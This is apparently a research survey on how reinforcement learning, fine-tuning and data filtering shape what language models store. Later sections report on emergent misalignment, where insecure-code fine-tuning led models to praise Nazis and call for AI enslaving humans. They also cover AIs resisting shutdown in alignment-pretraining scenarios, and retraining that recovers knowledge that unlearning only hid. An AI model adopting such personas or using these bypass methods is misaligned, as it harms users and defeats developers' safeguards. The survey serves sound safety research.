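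In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and 821 new ones. The table gives scores in percent.

| Training steps | Trained problems, pass@1 | Trained problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
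| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain on new problems and barely reduced pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Six algorithms gave similar results after the same kind of training.

Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues also measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers and found it as low as on the answers the base model was most likely to write itself. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning raised pass@k at every k.

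Two later studies support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model answered wrongly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. However, these problems were not very hard for the base model, since a single random sample was right 23.5% of the time. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes which outputs a model is likely to produce, while its internal representations of arithmetic errors stay much the same.

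### What a thousand samples can show

A correct answer among 1,000 samples proves that the base model can solve the problem, unless the answer was a lucky guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a pass@1,024 of about 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck, showed the same pattern.

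Even if a base model fails a problem 1,024 times, its probability of success could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that probability would fail all 1,024 attempts about one time in 20. Pass@k also can't distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero, although neither is useful to reinforcement learning on an ordinary budget.

A simple example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems with a probability of 2%, and training raises this to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems of this kind, which the base model rarely solves. In its model, training can settle on a wrong approach before the rare right one appears among the samples.

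A falling average can therefore hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows problems that a base model failed to solve in 256 samples. A substantial share of them became solvable during training, but a growing number of other problems became unsolvable. When the researchers restricted training to problems with no correct answer in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Some of the gains on individual problems could be due to chance. If the base model has a 0.001 probability of solving a problem in one sample, it would solve that problem in a second set of 256 samples 23% of the time without any training. The higher overall score is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on selecting problems that the base model had just failed.

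### When trained models solve more

Several studies report that reinforcement learning does more than change how often a model gives answers it could already produce. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), the 2025 paper on ProRL by Liu and others argues that prolonged reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. Its evidence includes artificial reasoning tasks on which the base models did badly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also finds that training length matters. A short run mostly taught correct formatting, but another 2,000 steps from the apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under a lenient scoring rule.

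*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint and finds gains in both pass@1 and pass@32. It suggests that pass@k stops improving when the model has already seen solutions to the same questions in fine-tuning. This can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, because they also skipped fine-tuning in their mathematics experiments. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of k, since 32 samples give a base model much less chance to catch up with the trained model than 256 or 1,024.

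With public models, nobody outside the developer knows exactly what the pretraining text contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by creating all the pretraining text themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each needing 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. A solution counted only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

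On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model still solved occasionally, raised pass@128. It also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost never succeeded. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 percentage points. Training on much easier or much harder problems worked less reliably.

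Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides tested tasks that pretraining covers to different degrees. Ordinary mathematics and programming benchmarks resemble text that pretraining covers heavily, so the answers already appear among many samples from the base model. Reinforcement learning can add more on tasks just beyond that coverage. The explanation fits the evidence well, although models trained only on word problems are much simpler than models trained on the web.

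### Counting the first successes

How many successes does a model need before reinforcement learning takes hold? Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this in a puzzle game with known probabilities. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest four times out of five. In one game out of 20, the lock has changed, the key never works, and only a hammer will open the chest. After two failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

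0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) = 57%,

so the player should switch to the hammer. The researchers trained small models on 9 million recorded games and varied how often the players in those games switched at the right moment.

When the recorded players switched after two failures in one in 23 decisions, nine of ten runs with small groups learned to switch. When they did so in at most one in 232, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Reinforcement learning even cut the small probability that the base models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards in the other games.

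Near the threshold, runs usually learned to switch tools for all nine pairs of obstacle and tool in the test or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine and 19 for some. One run never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The successful runs had apparently learned a general rule to try the other tool after repeated failures.

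The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups with at least one winning switch, which the researchers could calculate before training. A run had a 10% chance of success when that number was 10, 50% when it was about 35, and 90% when it was 80. The total number of attempts predicted the outcome less well. With 102,400 attempts in total, runs with groups of 4 or 16 succeeded nine times out of ten, while runs with groups of 256 succeeded once in ten. That many attempts make only 400 groups of 256, and about 20 of those have a changed lock, so even if all 20 contained a winning switch, the number of successful groups would be below 35. Repeating the same 400 problems eight times raised the number of successful runs from one to ten out of ten.

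The count also explains the failures at one switch in 232. With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. The figure of 35 applies only to this game and training method, and the largest model had 85 million parameters. But the result suggests that the same base model can fail to learn an ability on one training budget and learn it on a larger one.

Partial credit can also help training get started. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trains a model to produce a film quotation that it initially gives about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only the complete quotation earned a reward, but with finer-grained rewards the model reached nearly 50%. Partial credit gives failed answers different scores, so the model can learn from a group of answers which failures came closer. Intermediate results help with parity for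 much the same reason.

### Habits of checking and backtracking

The patterns that reinforcement learning needs can be ways of working through a problem, as well as particular answers. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compared two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

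Before training, Qwen was already more likely to check its results, abandon a failing approach, set subgoals and work backwards from the target. During training, it checked and backtracked much more often as its score rose. These two habits in effect let the model make several attempts within one answer. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the model can recognise success, ten attempts give it about a 40% chance, which provides plenty of correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

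To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama on examples that displayed them. Llama then improved as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. It did equally well when the example solutions displayed the habits but were all wrong. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help.

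The same habits can come from pretraining. The researchers found that checking and backtracking are infrequent even in mathematical web pages. They selected pages that contained such behaviour, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama then matched Qwen, but it improved only to a limited extent with a control set that the same model had rewritten from pages with little such behaviour. This is good evidence that the habits matter on Countdown, where answers are easy to check, but they may matter less in tasks where errors are harder to recognise.

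### How much exposure a skill needs

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much pretraining text a model needs before reinforcement learning can transfer a skill to a new setting. They pretrained base models on problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only on two-operation problems in a second setting, such as teachers in a school. They then used problems from both settings equally in reinforcement learning.

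When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skill to it. With 1%, they learned to solve even 20-operation problems in that setting. Pass@128 rose by up to 60 percentage points. On the harder problems, many correct solutions had a structure unlike those in the first setting, so the models did more than swap words such as "animals" for "teachers".

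In a run of 10 billion tokens, 1% is roughly 100 million tokens of simple examples. The threshold probably depends on model size and on what else is in the text, as it does for the biographies in the experiments by Gu and colleagues, so it would be a mistake to apply the 1% figure to web-scale pretraining.

Developers can also supply the missing exposure through mid-training, a stage shortly before reinforcement learning that continues next-token prediction on more specialised text. Zhang and colleagues found that, with total computation held fixed, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percentage points on the hardest problems. Giving reinforcement learning a small share of the computation worked best for pass@1 on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while a large share worked best on the hardest problems.

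### Combining stored skills

A model may have every skill a task needs and still never combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yuan and others that a model which had learned two functions f and g separately could learn f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning. Qu tested how much this depends on the model's starting point, using two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451.

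Qu fine-tuned three small models until they performed F and G separately with almost perfect accuracy. None of them solved any of 150 test problems that combined two to four operations, even with 64 samples per problem. The table shows what reinforcement learning added, in percent, when it started from these models and when they were first trained on 100 further examples of combined operations.

| Model | Combined examples | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@64, before and after |
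|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 63.3 → 99.1 |

Gemma succeeded without combined examples, but it still had some correct answers to start from. According to the training logs, before reinforcement learning it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples, which was apparently enough. A model that scores zero on a test set may therefore still produce some correct answers that can be rewarded during reinforcement learning.

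Another group of models learned F alone and then saw G only within 300 combined examples. They almost never managed G when asked for it separately, but they used it correctly inside some complete solutions. Reinforcement learning raised their pass@1 from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. G was weakly stored in these models, and testing each skill in isolation would not have detected it.

Similarly, *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems worked only if earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and others, whose models needed no such examples. A plausible explanation, based on Qu's Gemma result, is that one model may produce a few correct combinations by chance where another produces none.

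Larger models often already have some ability that reinforcement learning can build on. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of mathematics problems into single questions for reinforcement learning and tests models on chains of three. Training on joined problems rather than single ones raised accuracy from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter model. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) also finds gains on several benchmarks when only the final output is rewarded.

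Some combinations of skills are harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the structure of Countdown solutions during reinforcement learning. Models learned to solve problems with more numbers than those in training, and with structures absent from training. They mastered calculations that split evenly into two parts before those that formed one long chain, and some lopsided structures stayed difficult throughout.

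Training a model on separate skills is often not enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but they almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds little transfer when a harder task also requires an operation the model has never practised, such as dividing a set of points along a chosen dimension. Reinforcement learning thus combines skills more readily when the model already produces some combined solutions, and it is much less effective at creating an operation the model lacks.

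### Is there a fixed ceiling?

Yue and colleagues describe the trained models' abilities as bounded by those of the base model. This is largely accurate for their models over the range of k they tested, but as a general law it conflicts with the results from Zhang and colleagues and from Qu, where reinforcement learning raised pass@k well above the base model's level. Yue and colleagues restrict their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much longer training could overcome the limit.

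The mathematical results of 2026 rule out one strong version of the ceiling, in which a model can only reproduce solutions from its training text. Groundbreaking proofs of the kind that Pachocki reports from OpenAI's models can't have been memorised. But they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the base models improved at the same time, which could have raised the ceiling set by pretraining.

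Strengthening old behaviour is also hard to distinguish from creating something new in long proofs, because small gains per step multiply. If a base model gets each step right with a probability of 0.95, it would complete a 1,000-step proof about once in 2 × 10²² attempts. No feasible number of samples would contain the complete proof, even though each step is likely. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raises the probability per step to 0.999, the model completes the proof 37% of the time.

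Counting complete solutions can't distinguish this case from one in which the base model lacked a crucial idea. Qu proposes a more informative test, in which the model receives the first part of a verified solution and has to finish it. With a new proof, one could move the starting point forward step by step. If the base model continues correctly from almost every point, reinforcement learning mainly made its steps more reliable. If it keeps failing at one step, even when given all the earlier steps, that step is the best candidate for something reinforcement learning added.

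## How fine-tuning and data selection change what is stored

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model good answers to learn from, whereas reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes writes them itself. Developers collect between about a thousand and a few million requests with suitable replies, and gradient descent raises the probability of each token in the replies, as in pretraining. This dataset is small compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, and the weights usually change only slightly.

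A small change to a model's weights can greatly change its behaviour. Suppose someone types "What is the capital of Kenya?" into a base model. Web pages often list quiz questions one after another, so the model might give another question a probability of 98% and an answer only 2%. If fine-tuning multiplies the odds of an answer by 1,100, its probability rises to 96%. The link from Kenya to Nairobi was already in the weights, and fine-tuning only changed which continuation is more likely.

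### Style from a thousand examples

*LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and had crowd workers compare its replies with those of other models on 300 prompts. The LIMA model beat a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. According to an expert's answer in *OpenScholar* (2024), the LIMA model's replies were at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. *LIMA* interprets its results as strong support for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, while fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people.

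People preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases, and a well-written reply can win such a comparison without being right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that studies of this kind show only that shallow methods work to a certain degree, not how much of ordinary alignment training is shallow. Qu's experiments with strings of digits also go against a strict reading, because a hundred examples taught the Gemma model to combine operations it could previously perform only separately, which is more than a change of style.

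### Teaching facts the model has not stored

Facts are harder to add. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first sorted facts by whether Google's PaLM 2-S base model could already produce them. They asked about each fact using ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They called a fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was true of 36% of the facts.

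They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the known facts quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned everything in the set, but its accuracy elsewhere had fallen. A simple formula described the pattern well:

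accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·k − 8.3·u

Here k and u are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. For a set that is half known and half unknown facts, the formula gives an accuracy of 39.8% when the model has learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the unknown half. This falls to 36.4% when it has learned both halves completely.

The test questions were about different facts, so the fall means the model had become worse at recalling what it had stored. The clearest case is a model trained only on unknown facts. On test questions that the base model had always answered correctly, it scored 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Long training alone doesn't explain this drop, because a model trained for just as long on partly known facts still scored 97.5%.

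One explanation is that such examples teach the model to answer confidently when nothing in its weights supports the answer. Another is that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, as they did in an experiment described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). If a model has to learn that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County, the easiest change may be to make "Hubbard County" more likely after any question about a location. Both explanations could be correct.

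Gekhman and colleagues presented each fact as a question and an answer, which is probably close to the worst way to teach it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models could use the facts in biographies when several versions stated them in different words. A developer who wants to add knowledge can similarly generate many documents about it. Anthropic's alignment team reported in 2025 that it had changed a model's beliefs with synthetic documents.

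The method doesn't always work at scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite biology documents with false content, then mixed the results into the last part of pretraining, hoping that false beliefs would displace dangerous true ones. They found no convincing benefit, and the models often scored higher on the real questions than before. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that documents falsified one at a time don't produce a coherent false belief. Varied wording probably helps only if all the versions make the same claims.

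### Why longer pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

Even fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can damage what it has stored. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models this way, and all four lost some general abilities. Among models with the same fine-tuning loss, those trained with a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, had forgotten more, and their internal representations had turned further away from the base model's.

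According to the researchers, this happens because a longer step turns the representations in proportion to its length but lowers the loss less than proportionally. Suppose a small step turns them by one degree and lowers the loss by one unit, while a step twice as long turns them by two degrees and lowers the loss by 1.5 units. Lowering the loss by three units then takes either three small steps, which turn the representations by three degrees, or two large steps, which turn them by four.

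Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that the damage also depends on how long pretraining lasted. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks. Its overall performance was at the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining, though the drops were only two or three percent.

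They explain it with the two-layer linear network that Saxe and colleagues studied, which learns strong patterns first and weak ones later. Let the network be d units wide, and let fine-tuning act like a random shift of typical size γ in every weight. Learning one more pattern of strength σ changes the squared error after the shift by

2dγ²σ − σ².

The first term is the added damage, which occurs because the weights that carry the new pattern also amplify random shifts in the other layer. The second is the gain from knowing the pattern. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, a pattern of strength 1 produces a gain of 1 and damage of 0.5, while a pattern of strength 0.2 produces a gain of only 0.04 and damage of 0.1. Once the damage exceeds the gain, each further pattern improves the base model but makes the shifted model worse.

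Rofin and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the learning rate. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets a model settle where the loss curves more sharply, so a later update of the same size does more harm. The OLMo-1B copies came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later copies had both trained for longer and reached a lower rate. Springer and colleagues removed this difference in small models by lowering the rate to zero in every run, and longer pretraining still made the models more fragile. The two explanations are compatible, since a network that has learned more weak patterns may also have a loss that curves more sharply.

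The practical importance of this decline is uncertain. OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, and the small models on up to several thousand. OLMo-7B did not show it up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduce the damage, though the model sometimes learns the new task less well.

### Relearning speed as a test of storage

When fine-tuning stops a model from answering questions about a subject, the knowledge may be gone, or it may still be stored but blocked. Researchers can distinguish these cases by training the model further, because a model that still stores the knowledge soon answers correctly again once gradient descent removes the block.

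Learning speed alone can mislead, because a model that knows a lot of biology will learn medicine quickly even if it has never read a medical text. The best comparison is with a model pretrained in the same way but without the subject in question. O'Brien and colleagues built such models to find out whether developers could keep dangerous biological knowledge out of models whose weights anyone can download.

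The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker filter sent some flagged documents to a small classifier to check. They tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. Multiple-choice scores could have been misleading, since always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% right. They therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and also had the models score each answer separately. When scoring answers separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities were not noticeably worse.

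For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal vectors whenever it processes text on the forbidden subject. At first the two approaches worked about equally well. Then the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The model with circuit breaking soon recovered its knowledge of the subject, while the filtered models still lacked it. Since the Wikipedia text contained no relevant biology, circuit breaking must have left the facts in the weights.

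The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of direct retraining on 305 million tokens about the subject. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues admit that a determined attacker could easily run 10,000 steps, but they think good training data would be harder to obtain.

Models can still use facts that were filtered out of their training data if those facts appear in the prompt. When the prompt included a scientific abstract with the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and put the answer in the prompt.

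### Filtering single tokens

Filtering training data by whole documents is crude, because an article about farming may contain one sentence about a disease, and the filter must keep or delete both. Models can learn a surprising amount from short fragments. GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses this example to argue for filtering individual tokens.

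Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for harmful knowledge, out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used a small classifier to mark the medical tokens in educational web pages. In one version, the models read these tokens but were not trained to predict them. In the other, the researchers also replaced the tokens with a placeholder. With placeholders, the largest model's loss on medical articles matched that of an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as models grew.

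The figure of 7,000 slightly overstates the effect of filtering, because a model that never has to predict medical words will give them low probabilities even when it understands the context. On two sets of medical exam questions, which are a fairer test, the filtered models scored near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered their performance in biology and had no noticeable effect in other subjects.

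Relearning again distinguished absent knowledge from hidden knowledge. The researchers treated an unfiltered model with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's vectors for medical text in a random direction. Its initial loss on medical text was much higher than the filtered models' loss, so by that measure it seemed to contain the least medical knowledge. But its loss fell almost at once when retraining began. To match an untreated model, it needed 13 times fewer tokens than the model with placeholders and 1.5 times fewer than the one with document filtering.

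Filtering medical text out of a model's pretraining data can make it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, a model pretrained with placeholders in place of medical text refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more non-medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. The model pretrained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

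Filtering has worked less well against tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a small set of documents that a filter can find, whereas a model can be toxic without precise knowledge. Results from fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour suggest that such tendencies are stored broadly.

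### Insecure code and bad character

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for or mentioned. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. Its answers to harmless questions also began to include praise for Nazi ideology, harmful advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. Such content appeared in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and in none of the original model's. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend.

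The rate depends heavily on the questions, and was only 6% on a broader set of 48 (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). It also varied by model, from close to zero in weaker models to about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1.

In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause broad misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a lesson. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect. Erased safety training is not a good explanation either. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly misaligned, while a base model that had never had safety training did after training on insecure code. The base model's rate of misalignment is hard to measure, though, because it answered everything in code, and some answers could count as either insecure code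 or misalignment.

A natural explanation is that gradient descent learns shared patterns first. The 6,000 programs have different flaws, and each flaw needs its own small change to the weights. But if the weights already represent a character who harms people, making that character more likely raises the probability of all 6,000 answers at once. This advantage disappears when the user openly asks for insecure code, because a helpful character would write it too.

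### Characters from pretraining text

Several studies have looked for such a character inside the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal vectors into many features, few of which are active at once. The researchers trained it on the vectors that GPT-4o's base model produced for pretraining text. The feature that most strongly pushed the model towards misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

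*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening one of them made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

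Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's vectors for identical text when the speaker was described as reckless and when the speaker was described as cautious. The differences lay in much the same few directions for four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. However, the blocked model didn't learn the narrow bad behaviour either, so the block may have stopped it from learning anything harmful from the data, rather than only stopping the bad behaviour from spreading. The model had also already been through post-training, so the directions may not have come from pretraining.

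A model could in principle learn to give bad advice on one subject only. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises an argument by Soligo and others that a broad solution, which extends beyond that subject, is more stable, has a lower loss and matters more for predicting pretraining text. An artificial experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also suggests that pretraining affects how far misalignment spreads. Small models were pretrained with different amounts of misaligned data, then fine-tuned on one misaligned task. When that task was hard, more misaligned pretraining data nearly doubled the spread to other tasks relative to the effect on the fine-tuned task, from about 0.20 to 0.37, but it made little difference when the task was easy.

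### Distance instead of character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured the distance between the original model's vectors for a test question and its average vector for the fine-tuning questions. The smaller this distance, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Prompting a model to be evil produces no such pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's vectors before fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

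Format mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers dropped by 52.5% on average. This result is also evidence against a single, universal direction for bad character. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts that Soligo and others found nearly the same direction in models fine-tuned on different subjects. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, whose directions had a similarity of 0.77 (where 1 means identical), but found almost no similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

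Each data point averages up to 20 questions, which hides much of the variation between them, so the correlation of −0.73 is less impressive than it looks. Distance also predicts where harmful answers will appear, but doesn't explain why training on insecure code should produce praise for Nazis at all. Fine-tuning plausibly strengthens traits the model already represents, but mainly in contexts that resemble the training data. Betley and colleagues also found more misaligned answers when a question's format resembled that of the fine-tuning examples.

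Some of the evidence may reflect the measurements more than the models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that misalignment rates change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but most of this effect depended on response length. Nadaf's own small fine-tuning runs didn't reproduce the original contrast in behaviour. Models trained on code labelled as educational gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on plain insecure code.

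### What models read about AI

If models learn characters from text, then text about AI could influence how a model behaves when told it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. For two of them, about 1% of all tokens came from added synthetic documents in which AI systems faced a temptation, such as avoiding shutdown, and either gave in or resisted. The researchers then asked the base models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often they chose the bad one.

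| Text about AI | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones, and it worked even on scenarios without matching documents. Adding bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over to such scenarios. Identical post-training narrowed the gaps between the models but didn't close them. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well. But after post-training, the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one, which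 simple imitation doesn't explain. The good examples didn't protect against emergent misalignment.

Choosing between two written options is a narrow test, and the added documents describe very similar choices. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a model the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good documents and another on as many of the bad ones, then put both through reasoning training without any safety training. On the scenarios by Tice and colleagues, the copies still differed in the expected direction, but by less. In realistic conversations, they behaved about equally well on most tests. On agentic tasks, they did not differ significantly on average from each other or from a copy trained on neither set.

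The smaller number of documents probably isn't the main reason, since Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from 500 million tokens late in training. The two results are consistent if the documents mainly teach a model what an AI does in stories like these. OpenAI also found that both copies did at least as well in conversation as the copy without the documents. Its researchers suggest that in conversation, reading about alignment at all may matter more than whether the AI in the story behaves well.
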